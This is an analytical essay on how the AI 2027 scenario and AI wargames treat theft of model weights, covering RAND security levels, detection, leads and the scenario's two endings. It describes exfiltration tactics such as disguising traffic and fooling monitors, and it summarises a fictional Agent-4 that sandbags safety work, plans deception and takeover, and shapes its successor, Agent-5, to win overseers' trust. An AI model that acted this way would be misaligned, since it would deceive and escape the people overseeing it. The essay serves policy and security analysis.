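# How AI scenarios and wargames treat the theft of model weights

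## Model weights, leads, and how scenarios and wargames are made

People use scenarios and wargames to think through how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might develop and how companies and governments might react to it. Some of these exercises are stories about the future. In others, participants play the leaders of rival states and firms. In several published exercises, a rival state steals a leading developer's model. To follow those episodes, readers need to know what the thief gets, how people in the field measure a lead, and who in each exercise decides whether the victim finds out.

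### What a thief gets

Current AI models are large neural networks, and a model's weights are the numbers set inside its network by training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, uses the word for all the parameters that a model learns from its training data. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage. Weight theft means copying the weights out of the developer's systems without authorisation, which leaves the original in place.

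RAND singles out the weights because producing them requires the chips, data and research that make AI development expensive. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Anyone who wants to reproduce a model's weights must pay for all those inputs again. Someone who copies the file needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network) and computing power for inference (the work of producing answers) to run it. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

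Half a cent is trivial for one user, but a state that wants to serve millions of people, or run thousands of copies as automated researchers, needs data centres full of chips, which the stolen file does not supply. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recorded $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if developers get better answers mainly by letting a model compute for longer on each question, running a stolen model at the scale of leading models would cost far more than the theft saved in training. Ord makes the strong assumption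 that training runs stop growing, but a thief needs the chips even if they don't.

A thief who steals the file also doesn't get the engineers who know how to run and improve the model, or the developer's later updates. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is a written scenario in which China steals an American model. The developer updates that model's weights every day, so any stolen copy starts to fall behind within a day. The shortage of engineers matters less as models improve, because a model that can do AI research replaces some of them, and the thief is then limited more by a shortage of chips.

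### Algorithmic secrets and distillation

A rival can also steal a model's algorithmic secrets, the methods and insights behind it, without taking the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares the two kinds of theft. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while stolen secrets help it build successive generations of its own models, provided it has the chips, data and talent to apply them. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival that stole this technique before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model it went on to train.

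Secrets are far easier to carry than weights, and some fit into a few sentences of conversation. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) compares about one kilobyte of text, enough for a useful share of a month's most important insights, with two terabytes for the weights. (Dean calls this a difference of about a million times, but the two figures differ by a factor of two billion.) The two categories overlap a little, because a thief who studies stolen weights can recover some of the methods used to make them.

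Distillation requires no break-in. *MirageNet* (2026), a paper on protecting models that run on users' own devices, describes how an attacker queries the model through its ordinary interface, collects the pairs of inputs and outputs, and trains a replica on them. The replica generally acquires some of the original's abilities, and the attacker never sees the weights. RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes of attack, separately from breaking into the servers. Distillation makes it harder for a victim to tell why a rival's model has suddenly improved, since the cause could be stolen weights, stolen secrets, distillation or the rival's own good work.

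### RAND's security levels

Most discussions of weight theft use a scale of five security levels (SLs) from RAND's 2024 report. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND describes by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Team | Duration | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 person | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
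| SL2 | Professional hackers taking easy opportunities | 1 person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 10 people | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people | Years | Up to $1 billion |

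The figures are rough equivalents. Insiders at SL3, for instance, have much less money and expertise than a syndicate but already have access to the building and the network. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its class of attacker (at SL2 and SL4, most of that attacker's operations). RAND sets a weaker standard for SL5, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system can do this. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach, and its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In the undated talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and added that no one states this publicly.

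These definitions all concern whether an attack succeeds, not whether the victim notices it. RAND does recommend logging all sensitive interactions at SL2 and using automated anomaly detection and decoys at SL3, so a developer that moves up the scale probably also gets better at spotting intruders. But the levels don't specify how likely detection is. When a scenario places a developer at SL3, a reader can infer that a state agency with a hundred people and a year to work has a fair chance of getting in, but can infer very little about what the developer's security staff would see. RAND gives some reason for pessimism, noting that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years.

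### Leads and the research progress multiplier

People who write about AI competition usually state a lead in months. If one project reaches a given level of ability in January and its rival reaches it in July, the first has a six-month lead. If the rival steals the leader's best weights, it closes most of that gap in a day, at least for the model itself.

Calendar months become a poor measure once AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* therefore uses a research progress multiplier, which Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define in *Takeoff Forecast* as the number of weeks of work without AI that yield as much algorithmic progress as one week with it. Algorithmic progress, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it, means better software that lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. *Takeoff Forecast* assigns a multiplier of 25 to a "superhuman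 AI researcher", a system that does the job of the best human researcher but faster and in many copies.

With a multiplier of 25, a developer makes 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in two calendar months, or a little over four years' worth. With a multiplier of 1.5, it makes three months' worth. If the leader has a multiplier of 25 and its rival has one of 5, the rival makes 10 months of ordinary progress in those two months and falls another 40 months behind. If the rival steals the leader's model on the first day and has the chips to use it equally well, it keeps pace instead. This is why the scenarios treat the weights as a means of making the next model as well as a product.

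The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, which *AI 2027* estimates is about half of current AI progress, and excludes gains from adding chips. It is also relative to the ordinary pace of research. At a multiplier of 100, research that would have hit diminishing returns after five to ten years hits them after 18 to 37 days, which limits how long the fast period can last. The values are guesses, and Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer in December 2025 that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

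### What the victim may know

To say that a victim "finds out" about a theft runs together four pieces of knowledge:

- that a theft occurred, which is all that detection means here;
- who carried it out;
- which model, or which version of it, the thief took;
- how far the rival has come since.

The victim may learn that a theft happened, who did it and what was taken at different times, and not always in that order. Network logs may show a suspicious outflow of data but not who received it. An informant in the rival's laboratory may recognise the stolen model before the victim's security staff find any trace of a break-in. If the logs have gaps, the victim may know that somebody got in but not whether they took the newest version of the model or an older one.

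The rival's progress is the hardest to estimate because it keeps changing and depends on chips and staff that the rival has good reason to hide. If the stolen model multiplies the rival's rate of algorithmic progress by 25, a month-old intelligence report is out of date by 25 months of ordinary progress.

Different decisions require different parts of this knowledge. A developer can tighten its security as soon as it learns of a theft, even if it doesn't know who the culprit is, but a government that wants to retaliate has to know. The choice between racing ahead and slowing down depends mostly on how close the rival now is, which detecting the theft does not establish. In an exercise, the victim can get all four answers in one briefing, and so decide with far more information than discovering a break-in would provide.

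### Who decides what happens in an exercise

In wargaming, adjudication means deciding whether a move succeeds and who learns of it. It is the most useful thing to ask about in exercises that involve weight theft, and it differs between three kinds of exercise.

In a written scenario, the authors choose every event. The method goes back at least to the 1960s and Herman Kahn at RAND, and the oil company Shell made it famous with its planning for the 1973 oil crisis. Planners use scenarios to prepare for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. *AI 2027* had a more ambitious aim, predictive accuracy. Its authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and wrote another the same way, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Such a scenario lays out a chain of causes in enough detail for critics to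 challenge any link. Dean, for example, openly states the expectation that the US government would learn of the theft within a month. But the theft succeeds and the victim notices it because the authors wrote it that way, so the story cannot show how likely either event is. It also follows only one or two of a great many possible paths.

In a wargame, people play the opposing sides, and their choices change what happens next. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) sorts such games by size, from decision games of an hour or two, through tabletop exercises, to full wargames that last days and may take a year to prepare. Players choose whether to attempt a theft. Its success depends on a ruling by the facilitator or by a separate team of umpires called a white cell, or on a matrix that weighs the resources each side commits.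 In Intelligence Rising, the tabletop game that the paper describes, teams may keep an action secret and the facilitator then resolves it in private, so the rules allow a theft that the victim never hears about.

Games can reveal what people do when an opponent surprises them, which no single author can do alone. They are weaker evidence about theft itself, because players choose what to attempt, but the adjudicator's beliefs shape whether it succeeds and whether anyone notices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their 43 games had three facilitators in total, who had all helped design the game and relied on on-the-spot judgement to resolve free-form moves. Most of the players came from circles already interested in AI strategy. Games and scenarios also do not always provide independent evidence. *AI 2027* was based partly on tabletop exercises, so agreement between its story and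 those exercises counts for less than it seems to.

A crisis exercise starts from an event that the designers have fixed in advance. For example, officials are told that a foreign state has copied an American model, and they discuss what they would do. This may resemble what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game, where a facilitator presents a prompt, asks for decisions and probes the reasoning behind them. Such games often need no adjudication because the decisions do not change the story. When decisions do have outcomes, the designers have usually set them beforehand. An exercise like this can show which options officials choose, which they overlook, or whether two agencies both believe they are in charge. It is not evidence that the theft would have succeeded or that anyone would have told the officials about it. Designers also have a practical reason to assume the theft is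 detected, since officials who know of no theft have nothing to respond to.

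## The theft in AI 2027 and how the victim learns of it

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its director, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, led the work. Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full time and Romeo Dean part time, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that Dean produced the security forecast and wrote or helped with the matching parts of the story. The forecast and the story are not always consistent, however.

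To avoid singling out a real company, AI 2027 invents OpenBrain, which leads the field in the United States, and DeepCent, which leads it in China. OpenBrain finishes training its model Agent-1 around the end of 2025, and has Agent-2 by January 2027 and Agent-3 by March. It builds these models mainly to speed up its own research, so each one helps to produce the next.

Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. For large points such as the timing and the government's involvement, they wrote what they thought most likely, but they also filled in many smaller events, knowing that each was improbable by itself. Dean did forecast that the government would learn of the theft, but how it learns is a detail of the plot.

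The roughly 25 tabletop exercises behind the scenario may offer less support for the theft than one would expect from their number. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the group's own four-hour game, which starts in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder (an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply) and China has already stolen the weights. If the preparatory games started at the same point, they provided some evidence about how governments behave after a theft, but none about whether the theft would succeed or be noticed. The group starts there because it regards April 2027 as the last point in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. It also thinks no AI company is likely to become secure enough to stop China in the near future. The game seems to give China a better model than the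 story does, since in the story China gets Agent-2 but never gets the superhuman coder that follows it.

### The authors' dates

*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors considered the single most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less all the intellectual work that people do. Their median estimates were somewhat later, as they clarified in a note added in November 2025. Since then their estimates have moved in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That is the point at which a company would rather lay off all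 its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They relied mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. February 2027, the month of the theft, no longer looks early for a model like Agent-2, regardless of how plausible the theft itself is.

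### China's one chance

OpenBrain starts 2026 with the security of a fast-growing technology company of about 3,000 people, which AI 2027 places at SL2. About 5% of its staff work on security. They are good at it, but they mostly cannot impose rules that would slow research. By mid-2026 the company has reached SL3. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and China as a whole has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. China's weaker models are also holding back its work on algorithms. Chinese intelligence already routinely steals OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets, and it now steps up its plans to steal the weights.

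The agencies believe they can steal the weights with the help of their spies, but perhaps only once, because they expect OpenBrain to detect the theft and tighten its security. China's leaders have to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, by which time OpenBrain's defences may be too strong.

A rough calculation with the scenario's own multipliers shows why waiting is attractive. Agent-1 makes a developer's algorithmic research about 1.5 times as fast, and Agent-2 makes it about three times as fast. Suppose that China has enough chips to use either model fully and no useful research AI of its own. If it steals Agent-1 at the start of July 2026, it gains an extra half-month of ordinary progress each month, or 3.5 months by the start of February 2027. If it instead waits and steals Agent-2 in February, it gains two extra months of progress each month and passes the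 total from the earlier theft by mid-April. By the end of August, the early theft has yielded 7 extra months and the late one 14. On these figures, waiting gives the larger expected gain by then if the later attempt is more than half as likely to succeed as the earlier one.

The case for waiting is probably stronger than that, because DeepCent's own models are improving. Dean gives the company a multiplier of 1.5 by December 2026 without any stolen weights, so a copy of Agent-1 would have been nearly useless to DeepCent after about five months.

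Waiting is also risky. In the story, Russia tries to steal Agent-2 too, but fails because it waited too long and had not infiltrated the right places. China has to choose between stealing Agent-1 and waiting for Agent-2 only because it expects OpenBrain to notice a theft. If it expected to go unnoticed, it could take Agent-1 and come back for Agent-2.

### The morning of the theft

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself. About 200 people at the company and 50 in the government know what it can do. According to the notes to *AI 2027*, several of them are spies, often coerced rather than willing (people with family in China, for instance). In February the company demonstrates the model to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. The officials are most interested in its ability to hack. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President holds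 off and only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract.

The new requirements come too late to prevent the theft. China's leaders recognise Agent-2's value and order their spies and hackers to steal it. The attackers use an insider's access to reach the servers that run the model. The insider may be willing, coerced or unaware of the theft. The attackers copy the weights out in pieces and disguise the traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

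Early one morning, an AI agent, built on Agent-1, that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic flags an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. OpenBrain has already decided to keep the White House informed, because the executive branch is more or less the only body that could stop the company, and because it might find things out anyway.

The Americans learn of the theft very quickly, and they seem to know from the start which model was stolen. AI 2027 says the signs of a state operation are unmistakable, but those signs don't show which state was responsible. Russia is after the same model, and the attackers send the copy through several channels that hide its destination. The President nevertheless retaliates against DeepCent within the month. American intelligence must have established by then that the thief was China and not Russia, but the scenario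 doesn't describe how.

### Whether the alarm fits the rest of the account

AI 2027 calls the theft fast and non-covert in a technical note. In the same note, the attackers disguise the traffic and either fool or switch off the live monitoring. In the main text, however, a monitoring agent raises the alarm.

These statements can fit together if the disguise only has to delay detection. The attackers need two hours, and China already assumes that OpenBrain will eventually find out. If the monitor flagged the traffic after 90 minutes, or once the last piece had gone, the company would still phone the White House that morning. Switching off a monitor would also leave a trace, because security staff can see that a system has stopped reporting. On this reading, the alarm comes too late to stop the theft, which is consistent with the scenario, where nobody cuts the connection in time and China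 gets the whole file.

Attackers who can fool the live monitoring for two hours may also be able to tamper with the records that staff would check afterwards, especially with an administrator's access. In that case there might be no alarm that morning, or for a long time. AI 2027 doesn't explain why the disguise works against one system and fails against another, and the rest of its plot depends on that failure.

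The supplement is also less precise than the story about timing. Dean expects the US government to learn of the theft within four weeks. A small workshop poll put the odds of this near even, and Dean raised them slightly because the government would be paying closer attention to AI by then. That still leaves a large chance that the government won't know after a month. The story is consistent with this forecast, but it assumes the favourable outcome and has the alarm raised the same morning, almost as early as possible.

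If the White House learned of the theft a month late, the stolen model would already be speeding up Chinese research, because DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running efficiently on its mix of older and less compatible chips. Attackers need two hours to steal a model, and OpenBrain's connections would have stayed open to them for another month.

Dean forecasts when the government will learn of a theft, which may not be when the company does. In AI 2027, the company tells the government almost immediately. A real company might detect a suspicious transfer and spend weeks working out what was stolen before telling anyone outside. The government could also find out first, from a source in Beijing.

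### Secrets that leak without an alarm

OpenBrain notices little or nothing when it loses algorithmic secrets. AI 2027 supposes that by 2027 Chinese intelligence has had access to the company for years, keeps up to date with its methods and occasionally steals code. According to the scenario, this kind of theft is much harder to detect than a theft of weights.

Dean quantifies this by counting employees with "privileged access", meaning access to more than 10% of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. Dean assumes that about 0.5% of these employees pass secrets to the other side at the start, as spies or under coercion, which is roughly the rate among the thousand most important employees of the Manhattan Project. The rate peaks at 1% in 2026, when OpenBrain has 20 such people.

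After the theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain cuts the number of people with privileged access from 2,000 to 300. Its defence contract also requires security clearances for everyone who works on its models, and the company sidelines or dismisses some of its staff. One spy remains, who is not a Chinese national and might be a blackmail victim, a sympathiser or somebody mistaken about where the secrets are going. The government catches the spy only in August 2027, by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees. By then China has learned what Agent-3 can do and how it works, and has seen the plans for Agent-4.

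OpenBrain detects a two-hour theft of weights within the day, then misses a leak of secrets that lasts six more months under far stricter security. Both outcomes make sense if detection depends more on how much data leaves the building than on how vigilant the staff are, since secrets take up very little data. That assumption seems reasonable.

In their latest statement, Lifland and colleagues put more emphasis on the quieter theft, that of the training recipe. They write that if a developer trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and may be able to steal the weights as well.

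### The security forecast

Dean splits RAND's scale in two. A developer's weights security level is the class of attacker it can stop, with 95% probability, from stealing its best model's weights in under two months. Its secrets security level is the class it can stop, with the same probability, from taking more than one kilobyte of the past month's ten most important kilobytes of insights. Both definitions are stricter than RAND's original wording. The table gives Dean's forecasts for the branch in which OpenBrain keeps racing. A level of 3.8 means the developer has reached level 3 and meets most of the requirements for level 4.

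| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights level | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights level | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets level | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| DeepCent, secrets level | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| OpenBrain, staff with privileged access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
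| OpenBrain, staff leaking secrets | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepCent, staff with privileged access | 200 | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| DeepCent, staff leaking secrets | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In February 2027, OpenBrain's security level for its weights is between 3.3 and 3.8. That is below the level at which a developer can reliably stop even the standard operations of a leading state agency, so China's success in stealing them is unsurprising. DeepCent starts with almost no security, because Chinese developers publish their models and have little to hide. Its weight security passes OpenBrain's before the theft, because China fears American sabotage and has started to move its researchers to one isolated site. DeepCent improves the protection of its secrets later, once the stolen model has brought it close enough to the frontier to have secrets worth protecting.

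OpenBrain's later security scores depend on the theft being discovered. Dean expects the move from level 3 to level 5 to take about twelve months with top-priority help from the government, and says the government steps in partly because of the theft and partly because the models have become so capable. If nobody had discovered the theft, OpenBrain would probably have reached 4.3 later than August, and perhaps much later.

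Two details are inconsistent. Dean writes that OpenBrain reaches level 5 for secrets in 2028, after three to six months of further effort, but the forecast in the table gives December 2027. The size of the stolen file also varies. The technical note to the story puts Agent-2 at about three terabytes, while Dean puts the best models at eight terabytes in December 2026 and ten in April 2027. Neither discrepancy changes the plot, though a larger file would have taken longer to copy and given the monitor more to detect.

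### Why China steals only once

After the alarm, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and their first task is to prevent another theft. OpenBrain can't close every high-capacity connection out of its data centres, which would be the simplest robust measure, because the data centres that train its models have to exchange weights quickly. It shuts most of its external connections, monitors the essential ones more closely and adds an extra layer of encryption to them.

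By May the government is satisfied that the weights are safe for the time being. Agent-3 takes up about ten terabytes, and with the connections restricted, an attacker would now need more than three months to get it out. At three months, the transfer would run at around 1.3 megabytes a second, about 300 times slower than the theft of Agent-2, in which the attackers moved three terabytes in two hours.

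*AI 2027* describes this as a relatively quick fix that would slow progress fairly little, so it is unclear why OpenBrain had not done it before. Dean writes that the main challenge in reaching level 3 for weights is restricting high-capacity connections out of the data centres, and OpenBrain supposedly reached SL3 in mid-2026. Presumably it had closed some of these connections and left others open for speed. If so, the company's willingness to put up with the inconvenience changed more in February than its knowledge of how to protect the weights, and that willingness would not have changed if nobody had noticed the theft.

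The limit on outgoing data does not guarantee safety against an operation of RAND's highest class, which China could mount if it chose. AI 2027 also assumes that American agencies inspect the data centres thoroughly, have their spies on high alert, and are confident that they would know in advance if China were preparing such an attempt. They are this confident in May, even though they learned of the February theft after it began and a Chinese spy is still working inside OpenBrain.

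One of AI 2027's authors has since said that it is very plausible that China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and that the choice was a toss-up when they wrote the story. They settled on a single theft for two main reasons. OpenBrain and the government can quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, more importantly, slower. China is also only two or three months behind for most of 2027, so it has less to gain from another theft.

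These reasons reinforce each other. Suppose DeepCent is two months behind and copying Agent-3 takes three months. When the copy is complete, the stolen model is three months old. DeepCent's own best model is by then as good as the one OpenBrain had two months earlier, so it is better than the copy. Stealing a model is worthwhile only if the theft takes less time than the rival is behind. China's leaders consider a faster method in August, when the doves among them suggest trying harder for the weights, perhaps by getting people physically into a data centre. Someone who carried the data out by hand would avoid the limits on the network.

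The limits also protect less as models shrink. Dean projects that the best models will shrink from ten terabytes in April 2027 to eight in August and five in December, as AI researchers find ways to do more with smaller models. At a rate that lets ten terabytes out in three months, five terabytes would take six weeks, which is less than China's lag. OpenBrain would have to halve the permitted rate by December to keep the same protection. In August the White House does order OpenBrain to restrict its connections further, so AI 2027 may already account for something like this.

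A reader who commented on the draft before publication has since grown more doubtful of the limits, because developers have moved towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves may be able to compress what they take. The reader now guesses that China would have stolen at least the later stages of training of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights too. The reader still finds a single theft plausible, because OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes really good in December 2027, and an operation that takes a month or more could be carried out only a few times in that period.

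## What the theft does to the race and slowdown endings of AI 2027

When China steals Agent-2, DeepCent gets a model that is at most a day behind OpenBrain's. DeepCent then starts to fall behind again because OpenBrain improves its models faster. The size of the gap matters a great deal in autumn 2027, when OpenBrain and the US government have to decide whether to stop using a model that may be working against them.

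### The lead before and after the theft

In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and Dean expects it to stay there until the theft. By August 2027 it is two months behind. *AI 2027* gives no lead for the months in between, but the research progress multipliers give some indication of it. After October 2027 the story splits into two endings. A dash in the table means neither the story nor Dean's supplement gives a figure.

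| Date | How far DeepCent is behind | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2026 | About 6 months | 2 | 1.5 |
| Apr 2027 | – | 5 | 4 |
| Aug 2027 | 2 months | 25 | 10 |
| Nov 2027, race ending | 3 months | – | – |
| Dec 2027, race ending | – | 1,000 | 200 |
| Dec 2027, slowdown ending | Level | – | – |
| Feb 2028, slowdown ending | Slightly behind | 200 | 150 |

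DeepCent comes closest in April, two months after the theft, when its research goes almost as fast as OpenBrain's. By August it goes less than half as fast, which the scenario attributes mainly to a shortage of chips. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power and all American companies together have 70%, while China has 10%. China makes up for some of this by concentrating its chips in one project, with more than half of them at a single site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The scenario therefore credits DeepCent with the whole 10%. (One of its notes puts only about 75% of China's chips at DeepCent's disposal, which would make the share 7.5%.)

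OpenBrain's two-month lead in August 2027 also represents at least twice as much algorithmic progress as its six-month lead in mid-2026. Its multiplier is 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August, so in those two months the company makes between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress. In mid-2026 the multiplier was at most about 1.5, so the six-month lead amounted to eight or nine months of ordinary progress. At a multiplier of 10, DeepCent would need two to five months to reach OpenBrain's current position, which fits the story's claim that the gap is more likely to widen than to narrow.

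The officials in the story nevertheless talk about the lead in calendar months. When company leaders discuss whether to pause, they hear that DeepCent is "two months behind", which makes it seem closer than the multipliers suggest. That figure is still the right one for judging how long OpenBrain could stop completely, because the answer depends on how fast DeepCent would catch up, which would take months in either case.

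### Retaliation and sabotage

The President retaliates for the theft by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. China has been moving its chips to the Tianwan site since mid-2026 and already has 40% of its AI computing power there. The site is cut off from outside networks, and its staff are divided into groups that know little of each other's work. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. Meanwhile, DeepCent gets Agent-2 running.

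Being caught therefore does China little harm. It loses the chance of an easy second theft and faces more tension over Taiwan, but the retaliation doesn't undo its gains from the first. The damage from sabotage comes later and depends on how good each side's AI is at hacking.

Dean measures that ability by a "hacking horizon". A model with a 24-hour horizon can solve half of the hacking tasks that a top five-person professional team would need 24 hours to solve. The table gives the forecast for the race ending. Its slowdown figures show the share of a project's research progress multiplier lost to the other side's sabotage.

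| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Slowdown of DeepCent | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown of OpenBrain | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The 40% figure is based on a poll of ten people at an AI security workshop in January 2025. They estimated how many times better at hacking American AI would have to be before sabotage could add a month to the US lead within three months. Their answers came to about 23 times, which Dean treats as a range of 10 to 50. OpenBrain's advantage is only fourfold in August and reaches 50-fold in December.

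The forecast contains a small error. According to a footnote, OpenBrain's August multiplier is 25 but would have been 27.78 without Chinese sabotage. That is a 10% slowdown, which is the figure for DeepCent. Dean forecasts a 3% slowdown for OpenBrain, which would put its multiplier without sabotage at about 25.8. Either way, the effect on the story is slight.

There is more doubt about the general picture. One of the scenario's authors has since called sabotage under-explored and said the team assumed, with a lot of uncertainty, that the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out. The forecast matches this assumption until the summer of 2027 but not in December, when DeepCent loses eight times as large a share of its speed as OpenBrain does. If attackers had a larger advantage over defenders than the team assumed, both projects would slow down, and the story could change quite a bit. Both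 governments would have more time, and a two-month lead would matter less.

### The vote on Agent-4

The crisis that splits the story begins with Agent-4, an AI that OpenBrain builds in September 2027, and not with the theft. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and speeds up algorithmic progress about 50-fold. It is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those OpenBrain tried to give it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Its predecessor, Agent-3, finds evidence of the misalignment. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been putting part of its ability into doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its tasks require.

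OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent model. The company's leaders are interested, but all the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials and executives, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, with India, Israel, Russia and China joining in. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Its reasons are misalignment, job losses and the amount of power one company holds. Espionage isn't among them, and the contract dates from 2026, so the committee would probably have existed, and faced the same question, even if China had stolen nothing.

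The theft strengthens the case against stopping. Members who want to continue argue that the evidence of misalignment is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. They think the government could avoid that only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably by physically attacking its data centres, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and they consider both options extreme and unlikely. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

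This argument leaves out an option that the government already has. In August the White House prepared a plan to take data centres from the other American AI companies and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead came under threat. The White House would do this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Nobody mentions the plan in the scenario's account of the October debate, although it saves OpenBrain in the slowdown ending. If someone had raised it, the two-month gap would have been a much weaker reason to carry on.

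The committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6 to 4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, a difference of two votes. *AI 2027* explains the decision to slow down by public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. DeepCent is two months behind in both versions, so the story doesn't show how large a lead would have changed anyone's vote. The authors wrote the race ending first, which seemed most plausible to them, and added the slowdown ending afterwards to show how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. In notes to *AI 2027* they call slowing down the better choice, but they don't recommend either ending as a plan.

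### How the race ending uses the gap

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 inside the company in November.

Agent-5 then has to win the committee's trust, which the scenario describes as fairly easy. The members have already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind. Agent-5 offers to help with weapons research and to carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy.

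DeepCent is now three months behind. China's General Secretary understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that the country shouldn't stop when it is winning, and the President agrees.

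The best reason to doubt that the theft causes the race ending is that the people who use it to argue for racing find another argument as soon as their lead grows. In October, they consider a two-month lead too small to risk by stopping. In November, the lead is three months, and they consider it too valuable to give up. The size of the lead probably doesn't decide whether they race, and they might well have raced with a lead of six months.

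Real officials may be less predictable than those in AI 2027. The columnist Ross Douthat asked JD Vance, the US Vice President, whether, given the arms race, the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who had read the scenario, said he didn't know.

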